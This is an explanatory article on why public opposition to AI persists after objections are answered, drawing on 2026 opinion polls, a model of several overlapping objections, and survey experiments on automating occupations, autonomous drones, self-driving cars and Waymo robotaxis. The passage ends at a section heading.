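# Why public opposition to AI persists after stated objections are addressed

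## What people say about AI, and how opposition can outlast an answered objection

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) is the wish to stop or limit AI or some particular use of it. People who oppose AI usually give reasons, such as the water data centres use, the mistakes chatbots make or the jobs employers may cut. Companies and governments often reply to these reasons one at a time, by correcting a figure, improving a product or offering compensation. Some opponents then change their minds, but others remain opposed.

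A *stated objection* is the reason a person gives for opposing AI or one use of it, whether or not anything else lies behind that reason. Some people remain opposed after their stated objection has apparently been addressed, and why they do so matters to anyone who has to decide what to do about AI. If their opposition rests on the reasons they give, addressing those reasons should in time win their consent. If the reasons stand in for something else, such as resentment at having the technology forced on them, then a fix such as a better cooling system for a data center will change few minds. It is also possible that nobody addressed the reasons properly in the first place.

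### Opinion in 2026

More Americans hold a negative view of AI than a positive one, however pollsters put the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compiled five surveys from 2026 that all used probability samples, meaning that pollsters chose people at random rather than letting volunteers sign up. The non-partisan Pew Research Center found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 9% more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021. A Quinnipiac University telephone poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm.

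| Pollster, month of 2026 | What people had to judge | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Their own feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US over the next ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
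| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in their own day-to-day life | 55% | none offered | 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | none offered | 42% |

Whether a question offers a middle answer makes the largest visible difference to the results. When pollsters offered one, between 9% and 18% of people were positive about AI, with the 18% coming from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*. When they didn't, the positive share was 34% or 42%. The negative share is also higher without a middle answer, but by less. The five questions differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the middle answer, but it looks as if many people who choose the middle would favor AI if pressed. Pew's five-to-one ratio describes only people who lean clearly one way, so it is a poor guide to how the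 whole country would split on a yes-or-no question.

A second difference is what people have to judge. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. Answers can also depend on whether the question is about society or people's own lives. In the October poll, for which ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) is the main report, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% bad. At least 7% must therefore think AI is bad for society but good for them, and the true figure could be much higher. Pew found a similar gap in June, when 40% expected a negative impact on society and 31% on their own lives, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). The result from Quinnipiac University (2026) doesn't fit this pattern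 well, since the question was about people's own daily lives and 55% still chose harm. The lack of a middle answer probably explains part of that, though the October poll had none either.

People with strong views about AI are mostly negative. In the October poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Wider use has not made public opinion favorable overall. About half of American adults have now used a chatbot, up from a third in 2024, but Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) still found in *Americans and AI 2026* that views of AI's impact lean negative.

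The trend is harder to read than the level. Pew has the longest run of yearly figures, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The share more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, then 51%, 50% and 52% in the following years. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT reached the public. In 2021 Pew used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition first, which may have affected that year's answers a little. Gallup found that 40% thought AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's 55% was eleven points higher than its April 2025 figure, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). So over roughly the past year, Pew found almost no change, while Gallup and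 Quinnipiac found a marked turn against AI. Gallup's figures also suggest that negative opinion of AI can recede, since it fell by nine points in two years before rising again.

The United States is not typical. Pew asked people in 37 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, and the median share who were more concerned was 37%, with 41% equally concerned and excited, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*. Israel was the only country where the mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned. Within a week, Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Both results can be right, because a person who is equally hopeful and uneasy falls into Pew's middle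 category but may well tell Gallup that their feelings are positive overall.

Pew found worry about AI more widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) similarly reports high levels of worry in Western ones. Rich countries also differ widely from one another. In YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 49% of Spaniards and 42% of Danes expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the drawbacks, compared with 25% to 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. These differences are hard to explain by what AI is alone, without considering where people encounter it or who offers it to them.

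### Concern, opposition and addressed objections

The five questions in the table measure *concern*, which is worry about AI or an expectation that it will turn out badly. They don't measure *opposition*, which is wanting AI, or one use of it, stopped or limited. Many people are concerned about AI without opposing it.

In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults about AI's risk to society and their support for research involving AI (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Nearly half (48.6%) rated AI as highly risky for society, choosing one of the top two points on a five-point scale. Yet 61.2% agreed at least somewhat that they supported research involving AI, and only about 19% disagreed. Even if everyone who disagreed also rated the risk as high, at least 29% of the sample saw a high risk to society and did not oppose the research. However,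 a person can want scientists to study a technology and still want it kept out of schools or courts.

Worldwide surveys also find both optimism and unease about AI. In 2025, 59% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while 52% said the products made them nervous, according to *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The polling company Ipsos, which has tracked attitudes in 32 countries for five years, found almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness, and in its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) it is increasingly the same people who report both.

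Poll questions about the pace of AI come closer to measuring opposition. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on another poll from that month, summed up the public's wish as slowing development without stopping it. Wanting a slower pace counts as opposition because it means wanting a limit, but some rule or delay could satisfy it. Opposition to one use of AI can also be more widespread than opposition to AI in general. About two-thirds of respondents in the October ABC poll, for example, opposed building new data centres.

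How people feel about AI depends heavily on how it is used. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found people more supportive where AI seems to extend what humans can do, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance. They also criticise researchers for using perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust almost interchangeably, although acceptance means willingness to use AI and an opinion is a stated judgement. Someone may use a chatbot every day and still vote to restrict it. Nearly 60% of the studies they reviewed were surveys, and about 12% were survey experiments, in which researchers change something and see whether people's answers change too. Ordinary surveys are good at finding out what people object to, but they cannot establish what people would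 think if the objection were gone.

An objection can be answered without being addressed. An *addressed objection* is one whose factual basis someone has removed or compensated for. Suppose patients object to an AI tool that reads X-rays because it misses tumours. The hospital might reply that such misses are rare, promise a better version next year, or install the better version and measure a fall in missed tumours. Only the last of these addresses the objection. A promise, however sincere, does not count until the hospital has kept it, because until then a patient who goes on objecting is only declining to treat a forecast as a fact.

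By this definition, much of the opposition that seems stubborn rests on objections nobody has addressed yet. Job loss has been among the leading reasons for Americans' concern since at least 2021, and McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Nobody can have removed the basis for that objection yet, because the twenty years have not passed. An economist's reassurance is an argument about the future, and a retraining fund is a promise until it has paid the people who lost work. The persistence that needs explaining occurs only when a person raises an objection, someone addresses it, and the same person still opposes the use of AI in question.

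### Five explanations

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the possible explanations for persistent opposition. A city starts using an AI system to screen claims for housing benefit, and a resident objects that it turns down people who qualify. The city replaces it with a version that makes fewer mistakes than city staff did and publishes the figures, but the resident still wants the city to stop using it.

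Perhaps the mistakes have not stopped, or the resident does not believe that they have. An average can improve while one group of claimants does as badly as before, and a table of figures on a city website is weak evidence to someone whose neighbour lost a claim last month. If this explanation is right, the people who remain opposed will be those who say the system still gets claims wrong, and their number will shrink as the repair becomes more complete and easier to check. Researchers cannot rule this out without asking whether people believed the answer. They should consider this explanation first because it assumes only ordinary doubt about whether the problem was fixed.

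The resident may also have had other objections from the start. For example, the system might share claimants' data with a contractor, and the city might have let some of its clerks go. Each of these would be reason enough to oppose the system, and the resident mentioned the mistakes because they came to mind first or seemed most likely to persuade the council. If so, people who objected only to the mistakes will stop opposing the system once the mistakes stop, others will continue, and opposition will collapse if the city deals with every objection. This explanation requires that people already had the other objections before the city fixed the mistakes. Researchers need to record objections before the city acts, because otherwise they can't tell an old second objection from one that somebody thought of afterwards to defend a position already taken.

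The third explanation is that people object to how the risk is imposed on them, regardless of its size. Nobody consulted the claimants, they cannot ask for a person to decide instead, and the money saved goes to some other part of the budget. A resident who minds this could accept every figure on the error rate and still object. An experimenter can test this explanation by holding the error rate fixed and changing the terms, for example by letting claimants choose a human decision or vote on the scheme. If opposition falls then, but hardly changes when the city halves the error rate again, the complaint was about the imposition. A claimant who can opt out also faces less risk of a wrong decision, so the experimenter has to make sure that the size of the risk stays the same.

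Distrusting whoever answers an objection is easy to confuse with doubting the answer, and people often do both, but proof can remove the doubt and leave the distrust. A resident who only doubts the figures should be satisfied by a demonstration that anyone can check, while one who distrusts the city can watch the same demonstration, agree that the system works today, and still expect the city to swap in a cheaper version as soon as attention has moved on. To detect distrust, a researcher would keep the facts identical and vary who vouches for them, or who has the power to switch the system off. If residents accept an assurance from a tenants' association but reject the same one from the city or the supplier, the obstacle was distrust of the source.

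Finally, the resident may think it wrong for a machine to decide whether a person can afford a home, whatever its error rate. If the opposition is a moral rule like this, none of the other changes will make a difference, including a perfect error record, a vote and a trusted auditor, and the resident would have said so before the city did anything. Some Americans say this about AI as a whole. Eom and colleagues asked people whether "regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence", and 26.5% agreed at least somewhat, although only 7.1% agreed strongly and nearly half disagreed. Those figures probably overstate how many people hold a moral rule in the strict sense, because agreeing with a survey statement is easy and this one mentions only benefits. A person could agree because the harms seem overwhelming, and might reconsider if the harms went away.

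Ruling out a person's stated objections is not enough to show that they oppose AI because of a moral rule. Someone who stays opposed after the city has dealt with four objections may have a fifth that the researcher didn't think to ask about. The researcher can ask people to imagine that every harm is gone, but many won't be able to, and those people's answers will reflect their disbelief. Direct evidence is better, such as a person saying unprompted that the harms are irrelevant, or objecting just as much when other people would bear all the consequences.

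The five explanations are compatible. Different people at the same public meeting may fit different ones, and one person can both distrust the city and have a second objection. Researchers can hope to estimate how much of the opposition each explanation accounts for in a given place and for a given use of AI.

### The arithmetic of several objections

Of the five explanations, people most easily underestimate the effects of the one that says a person's other objections are enough to sustain opposition. Suppose three objections to AI are common in a town, about errors, jobs and water, and half of the residents hold each one. The objections are independent, so knowing that a person holds one gives no clue about whether they hold the others. Each is also sufficient, so anyone who holds at least one opposes AI.

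The share of residents with no objection is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so the remaining 87.5% oppose AI. Now suppose someone fully resolves the objection about water, and every resident believes it has been resolved. The share with neither of the two remaining objections is ½ × ½, or 25%, so 75% still oppose AI, a drop of 12.5 percentage points.

The residents who changed their minds were those whose only objection was water. Half of the town held the water objection, and three-quarters of that half also objected over errors, jobs, or both. So three out of four people whose water objection was fully met still oppose AI. They were all sincere about water, and their other objections explain their continued opposition without any hidden motive.

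Removing the first objection reduces opposition from 87.5% to 75%, removing the second reduces it to 50%, and removing the third reduces it to zero, so each removal has twice the effect of the one before. A company that gave up after the first concession because it gained so little would conclude that concessions do not work, even though the later ones would have reduced opposition much more.

In general, if there are *n* independent objections and a share *p* of the public holds each, the share opposed is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and removing one objection lowers it by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. With five objections instead of three, and *p* still at one half, removing one lowers opposition from 96.9% to 93.8%. A drop of about three points is hard to distinguish from chance in an ordinary poll. The AP-NORC survey of 2,140 people, for example, had a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 points.

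These results depend on the two assumptions, and both could be wrong. Objections may well cluster in the same people. In the extreme case, half the town holds all three objections and the other half holds none. Opposition is then 50%, and removing one or even two objections changes nobody's mind. At the other extreme, a separate group holds each objection, and everyone whose objection is removed stops opposing AI. Independence lies between these extremes. The limited evidence suggests overlap, since majorities in the October ABC poll rated each of four risks as high, which is possible only if many people worry about several risks at once.

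Whether a single objection is enough to make someone oppose AI matters even more. Suppose a resident opposes AI only when holding at least two of the three objections. Opposition then starts at 50%, and removing the water objection cuts it to 25%. Of the opponents who had objected to water, only one in three remains opposed, compared with three in four when a single objection was enough. Whether a concession looks futile or effective can therefore depend on how people combine their reasons. Pollsters hardly ever ask about this, and it can't be worked out from the percentage of people who hold each objection.

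The calculation gives a baseline for judging other explanations. If most people stay opposed after one objection is resolved, that is not evidence of distrust or moral conviction, because their other objections could explain it. Better evidence comes from people who named only one objection beforehand despite having every chance to name more, accept that it no longer applies, and still oppose AI. For them, a second objection is an unlikely explanation, so it is reasonable to consider how the risk is imposed, trust, and moral rules.

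### Steady totals and changing people

Repeated polls seem to offer an easier way to study persistence. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. AI systems improved enormously between the two polls, which could mean that the same half of the country had heard the answers and was unmoved by them.

The breakdown by age in McClain and Park does not support that conclusion. The share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The other two age groups moved by two or three points, in opposite directions. The total stayed steady because the large rise and the large fall offset each other. Gallup found a similar pattern. Its total for "more harm than good" was almost the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), but the share among 18-to-29-year-olds rose from 30% to 47%,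 so it must have fallen among older adults taken together.

New opponents can replace persuaded ones without changing the overall poll figure. If reassurance wins over ten people in a hundred during a year in which ten others become alarmed, the figure stays the same, and an observer may conclude that reassurance has failed. The new opponents may also have quite different reasons from those who were persuaded. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expect job losses has risen by twelve points since 2024, compared with only three points among those aged 50 to 64.

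Comparing age groups understates how many people changed their views, because opposite changes within a group can cancel out. Each group's membership also shifts slightly as people age, so someone who was 48 in 2023 had moved into the 50-to-64 group by 2026. To measure how many individuals kept their view, a researcher has to ask the same people twice and compare each person's answers. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so this comparison is possible in principle for people who took part in both years. It would also require a question about what each person objected to the first time.

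## What happens when an experiment removes the objection

To test whether people mean their objections, some researchers ask the same person twice in one survey whether they would accept some use of AI. The second time, the researchers stipulate that the AI no longer has the fault people complain about. Anyone who says no the first time and yes the second was probably objecting to the fault. Other researchers put the two versions of the question to separate, randomly chosen groups. In both kinds of study, much of the resistance fades. It is harder to establish what the remaining resistance consists of.

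### Better and cheaper AI in 940 occupations

In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked Americans which jobs they would hand over to machines. They wanted to separate performance-based resistance, which fades as AI gets better or cheaper, from principle-based resistance, which does not. Their 2,357 participants, matched to the census with quotas, each rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated each occupation once under current AI and once under an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people.

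The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. Support rose most for jobs that few people have moral objections to automating, such as clerical work, data entry and transportation planning. It hardly changed for clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

Friis and Riley developed a 1-to-7 scale of *moral repugnance*, the feeling that using AI for a job is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. Its questions cover human dignity, betrayal and the idea that some things are forbidden. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64) and administrative law judges (5.62). File clerks scored lowest at 2.17. Friis and Riley class 12% of occupations as off limits because people find their automation morally repugnant.

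Athletes also score near the top of the scale, at 5.52, and their case suggests another reason why better performance might not matter. Spectators come to see what people can do, so a machine that runs faster than any sprinter does not do the sprinter's job better. Some respondents may think of clergy similarly. If they see a human presence as part of the service, they would not want an AI that "outperforms" a priest, and they can reject it without holding any moral rule about machines.

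The resistance is mostly to AI replacing people, and most of those who want a human in a job evidently don't mind that person using AI. Support was 94% to 96% when the question was about AI as an aid to the worker, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

The results for single occupations are rough. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, ten from each participant and about 25 for each occupation. With 25 people answering a yes-or-no question, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. That is too few people to tell whether a machine priest is seen as worse than a machine childminder, but the gap between either of them and a file clerk is far too large to be chance. The figures for all 940 occupations combined are much more precise than those for any single one.

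### The occupations that are neither accepted nor repugnant

The public initially resisted automating 70% of occupations. Once AI is good enough, 58% of all occupations are acceptable to automate, 12% are off limits because people find automating them morally repugnant, and 30% are still unacceptable but not repugnant enough to count as off limits. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations comes from performance concerns. That may be right, but only 40% of the occupations people initially resisted automating became acceptable when AI improved.

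Part of the gap may come from where the researchers drew their lines. An occupation in which support rose from 20% to 45% would have changed a great deal and might still count as unsupported. Repugnance is also a matter of degree, and an occupation just short of the cut-off can still make many people uneasy. Friis and Riley describe "moral friction zones", where AI is capable of the work but people still reject it, with school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples. (There is an opposite case too, since people would already accept machines as cashiers and conveyor operators, although AI cannot yet fully do those jobs.)

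People probably also had objections that the researchers did not remove. The imagined AI was better and cheaper, which addresses errors and cost. Nobody told participants that the displaced workers would find other jobs, that someone would answer for the machine's decisions, or that the savings would reach customers. The second question gave anyone worried about employment more reason to object than the first, because an AI that outperforms people at lower cost is more likely to replace them. The occupations in which people resisted AI tend to pay more, which is consistent with wanting to protect good jobs, although Friis and Riley did not design the survey to test that. As in the example of the town with three objections, some people may have stayed opposed because only one of their reasons had been removed.

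### Drones that hit fewer civilians

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a narrower experiment, on autonomous weapons, that varied one objection by degrees. In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans about a fictional United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander has to strike a suspected training camp and can send either a drone whose human pilot chooses the target or one whose computer program does. The researchers randomly varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, and asked participants which drone they preferred.

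With no information about risk, only 7% of people preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who choose the autonomous drone divided by the number who don't, so 7% corresponds to odds of about 0.075. Telling people that the risk was equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, or 13% of people. The last column of the table converts the result of each step to a percentage in the same way, so its figures are approximate.

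| What participants learned about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher with the human pilot | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

When the machine was only as accurate as the pilot, 87% of participants still chose the pilot. Making the machine slightly more accurate changed the preference of almost half the participants, so many of the 87% were not strongly opposed to it. They leaned towards a human when the options were otherwise equal, and gave up that preference for a modest reduction in civilian deaths. About a third of participants stayed with the pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to kill the wrong people, and widening the machine's advantage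 hardly reduced their number.

Participants had to pick one drone or the other, though, for a strike the commander had already decided on. Someone who chose the autonomous drone because it would kill fewer villagers could still want a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

Rosendorf and his colleagues also tried to remove the objection that these weapons would be unaccountable, which about 53% of opponents had agreed with in an earlier international survey. They told one group that the risk was equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than the group told only that the risk was equal. Participants may have discounted the assurance as just a promise, but people who explained their choice in their own words rarely mentioned responsibility. In a separate sample of 1,037 people,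 those who thought accountability harder to establish for autonomous drones were no less likely to choose them. Many people seem to agree with the accountability objection when a pollster reads it to them, but it doesn't seem to decide their choice, so even a perfect answer to it would change little.

A month later, 836 of the participants answered questions about human dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those with stronger moral concerns were more likely to have chosen the pilot, but many seemed willing to set these concerns aside once the autonomous drone had even a modest advantage in accuracy. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures principled opposition by agreement with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper acknowledges that this cannot test opposition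 that depends on outcomes, which would require varying the expected harm or performance. People who say that consequences are irrelevant may still take them into account when a survey spells them out.

### Judging a decision and judging a permission

The wording of a question can also create or hide aversion. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) asked about self-driving cars in two ways. Their 529 participants were mostly students at universities in seven countries. Each saw fifteen scenarios in which a car could not avoid hitting one of two sets of pedestrians, and rated the driver's choice between them from one to five stars. Some were told that the driver was a person and others that it was an AI, so a difference in ratings would show a bias for or against the AI.

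The AI's choices scored 0.10 stars higher on average than the human drivers', a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But when the researchers then asked directly whether it was acceptable that experienced drivers, or autonomous cars, "are allowed to make ethical decisions", the cars scored 0.66 stars lower than the human drivers.

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suspected that people's answers partly reflected what they thought society believed, so they randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the direct question. In the plain version, participants rated the cars 0.80 stars lower than human drivers. When participants were asked for their personal opinion regardless of what society may think, the gap shrank by 0.42 stars, to about 0.38. When they were asked what society thinks, the gap was 0.82, almost the same as in the plain version.

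From this they estimated how much weight people gave to society's view when nobody told them whose view to give. Suppose the plain answer is a mixture, with a weight λ on what people believe society thinks and 1 − λ on what they think themselves. The plain answer then lies a fraction λ of the way from their own view to society's. It was 0.419 stars from the first and 0.019 from the second, so

λ = 0.419 ÷ (0.419 + 0.019) ≈ 0.96.

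The estimate is imprecise, but the data rule out a weight of zero and are compatible with a weight of one. If the result holds outside student samples, polls that ask whether AI should be allowed to do something may partly measure what people believe their neighbours think. Opposition could then persist in the polls after many people had privately dropped it, because they still assumed that others objected.

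Caro-Burnett and Kaneko regard the indirect method as the better guide to individual preferences, but that is open to dispute because the two methods measure different things. A person can think the car made the right choice and still deny that a car should have the authority to make it. Star ratings for individual crashes don't capture that objection. People's personal opinions of the cars also remained about 0.4 stars below those of human drivers, so beliefs about society don't explain all of the aversion.

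In a second experiment, with 563 people, the researchers varied how a fictional government introduced the cars. Among participants who opposed introducing them, a chance to vote raised later ratings of the cars' choices, and a decision imposed by the government lowered them. The researchers had fixed the vote so that the cars always won.

### Whether people believe the stipulation

People who are told that a machine makes fewer mistakes may not believe it. Rosendorf and his colleagues gave the drone scenario, without any risk figures, to 300 people outside the main experiment and asked them to estimate the risk of misidentifying a target. On average, they put it at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. To believe that the autonomous drone was safer, participants who read this in the main experiment therefore had to set aside what most people in their position assumed.

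The researchers kept their risk figures conservative so that the scenario would be plausible, and they asked participants afterwards what percentage they had read. That question identified people who weren't paying attention, but not people who remembered the figure and thought the military had made it up. Those people would choose the human pilot, and their responses would look the same as those of people with a moral objection.

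About 34% of participants preferred the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer, but some of them may not have believed the safety figures. Nobody measured how many participants disbelieved them, and even a small share would change the interpretation a lot. If one participant in five disbelieved the figures and chose the pilot for that reason, they would account for 20 of the 34 percentage points. The other 14 points would come from the 80% who believed the figures, so 17.5% of believers would have preferred the pilot. If one in three disbelieved the figures and chose the pilot for that reason, almost no resistance would be left to explain.

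Disbelief is probably an even bigger problem for Friis and Riley's results, because it is unlikely to be the same for every job. Most people can imagine software that files documents better than a clerk, but an AI that looks after a toddler better than an experienced carer is much harder to imagine, and a parent may refuse to try. The stipulation is therefore often least believable for the occupations that score highest for repugnance. The scale helps because it measures wrongness separately, but someone who privately expects the machine to hurt the child will also call its use wrong.

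Hypothetical answers can also make people seem more accepting of automation than they are. Respondents who tell a survey that a machine may do the accounts don't have to live with its mistakes or lose a job to it. Friis and Riley's participants also rated the same occupation twice with only performance and cost changed, so some may have guessed which answers were expected to change. The rise from 30% to 58% could therefore overstate how many people would accept automation in practice, even as disbelief makes the remaining resistance look more principled than it is.

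Experimenters could ask respondents how well they think the AI would really perform and separately analyse those who accept the premise. This would only partly solve the problem, because people who believe reassuring claims about AI probably trusted it more to begin with. Their answers would not show what sceptics would do if they were convinced.

### Finding the people who never switch

A newer experiment is meant to find out how much improvement each person requires and whether any amount would be enough. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan to survey about 1,500 American adults in the second half of May 2026. They would assign half to consider autonomous weapons and half to consider AI judges. Within each half, some would consider a fully autonomous system and others a system in which a human authorises or can override each decision.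 Human oversight, like letting users adjust an algorithm's output, gives people control as well as a possible check on errors, so a difference between these groups would not by itself show which of the two mattered.

Participants first choose between human decision-makers and an AI that gets the same results. Chan and Kurtis then offer improvements of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and people who still refuse get offers of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The improvement at which a person accepts the AI is their *switching point*. Participants go through separate sequences for performance, for protecting civilians or treating groups equally, and for financial savings. A *never-switcher* on one of these dimensions refuses every improvement in it, and a never-switcher in the strictest sense refuses every improvement on all three. Using separate sequences makes it possible to distinguish someone who would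 accept an AI judge that treated defendants more equally, but not one that only saved money, from someone who would accept no AI judge at all.

This is a clear advance on asking about a single better and cheaper AI. But it still offers the improvements one at a time before turning to trade-offs, so a person with two objections, each sufficient on its own, could refuse every one of those offers. The registered outcomes include moral judgements, trust in institutions and participants' reasons in their own words, which would all help to explain a refusal, but they don't include a direct question about whether participants believed the improvement was real.

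Chan and Kurtis also planned a behavioural measure of opposition. They set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in question: Stop Killer Robots for weapons, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law for judges. A participant can leave the donation alone and earn a bonus of 75 cents, raise or cut it by $50 and earn 50 cents, or double or cancel it and earn nothing. An opponent of AI therefore has to give up money to send more to the campaign. Participants can instead let a computer choose at random, an option meant to identify people who don't care either way.

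Doubling the donation costs a participant 75 cents and sends the campaign another $100. Only one randomly selected participant's choice takes effect, so the expected cost to each of the 1,500 participants is about a twentieth of a cent. Someone who won't pay even that can hardly feel strongly, but paying it doesn't show that a person would accept a real sacrifice. The registry, last updated on 18 May 2026, lists the study as in development and gives no results.

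### Robotaxis after the safety record improved

Robotaxis are a case where the improvement has already happened. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and people who expected them to crash more than human drivers can now check. Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers did, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, independently found that Waymo's crash rate was also lower than that of human drivers, by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

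The record is limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and because catastrophic crashes are rare enough that comparisons of them rest on few cases. But in the cities where the cars operate, the objection that they crash more often than people do has now been addressed.

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports a July 2025 poll of 802 San Francisco voters in which two-thirds supported robotaxis, up from fewer than half in 2023. Strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours robotaxis, so its figures warrant some caution. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll, reported by Mass Transit, also found residents largely positive about the cars, after early hostility in which some people disabled them by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

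The shift does not prove that the safety record was responsible. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) credits the cars' safety, but also says that people quickly change their minds about a new technology as they get used to it. National figures suggest that getting used to the cars plays a large role. Anyone in the country can read the crash statistics, yet an index of national confidence in self-driving cars, which J.D. Power (2026) produces with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has stayed essentially flat for three years after starting at 37 on a 100-point scale. Few Americans have first-hand experience of the cars. In February 2026, 5% of adults said that they had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), while Batur and Pendyala put the figure at about one in fourteen in their survey of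 8,567 adults.

InsideEVs reports that acceptance is higher in cities where Waymo operates than elsewhere. Some of that difference may have existed before the cars arrived, since a company can choose where to start. The San Francisco polls avoid this problem by following one city over time, but they sampled different voters each time, so some of the change could come from people moving in and out. Still, strong opposition fell by more than half within two years, which is hard to attribute to that alone, so many San Franciscans must have changed their minds.

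An assurance of safety has much less effect. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* describes a national survey for the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report in which 53% of people said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi. Even when assured that the taxis were 100% safe, 42% remained against them. Evidence might still move those 42%, because no car is 100% safe and a sensible person might distrust anyone who said that one was. San Franciscans had better evidence than an assurance, because they could watch the cars every day and ride in them.

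People in one city also have reasons to doubt that another city's results apply to them. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports a November 2026 poll in which Torontonians were willing to let Waymo test its cars, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. Waymo's analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, none of which has winters like Toronto's. Someone who wants to see the cars handle snow before giving up the human driver has an objection about performance that nobody has yet addressed.

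San Francisco's remaining critics also have complaints that the crash record doesn't address. A CNN investigation, summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), reported that robotaxis have disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, Pho (2026) reported in July that a member of Congress had proposed federal standards to stop the cars from blocking first responders, but a proposal alone does not solve the problem. Kucera (2026), in *Op-Ed*, objects to the cars driving around empty and to giving one of the world's most valuable companies free use of kerb space that residents pay for. One opinion article cannot show how many San Franciscans agree, but someone who holds this view could accept every safety figure Waymo publishes and still want the city to charge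 for the kerb.

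## Dread, unfamiliar risks and missing benefits

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge a risk by much more than its expected number of victims. People also care how frightening the harm is, how well anyone understands it, and what they get in exchange for accepting the risk. Companies and officials usually answer objections with crash rates or error rates, which measure how often a technology does harm, and assume that people will worry less as these rates fall. But someone can accept a true answer about error rates and still oppose the technology for these other reasons.

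### Rating hazards on many scales

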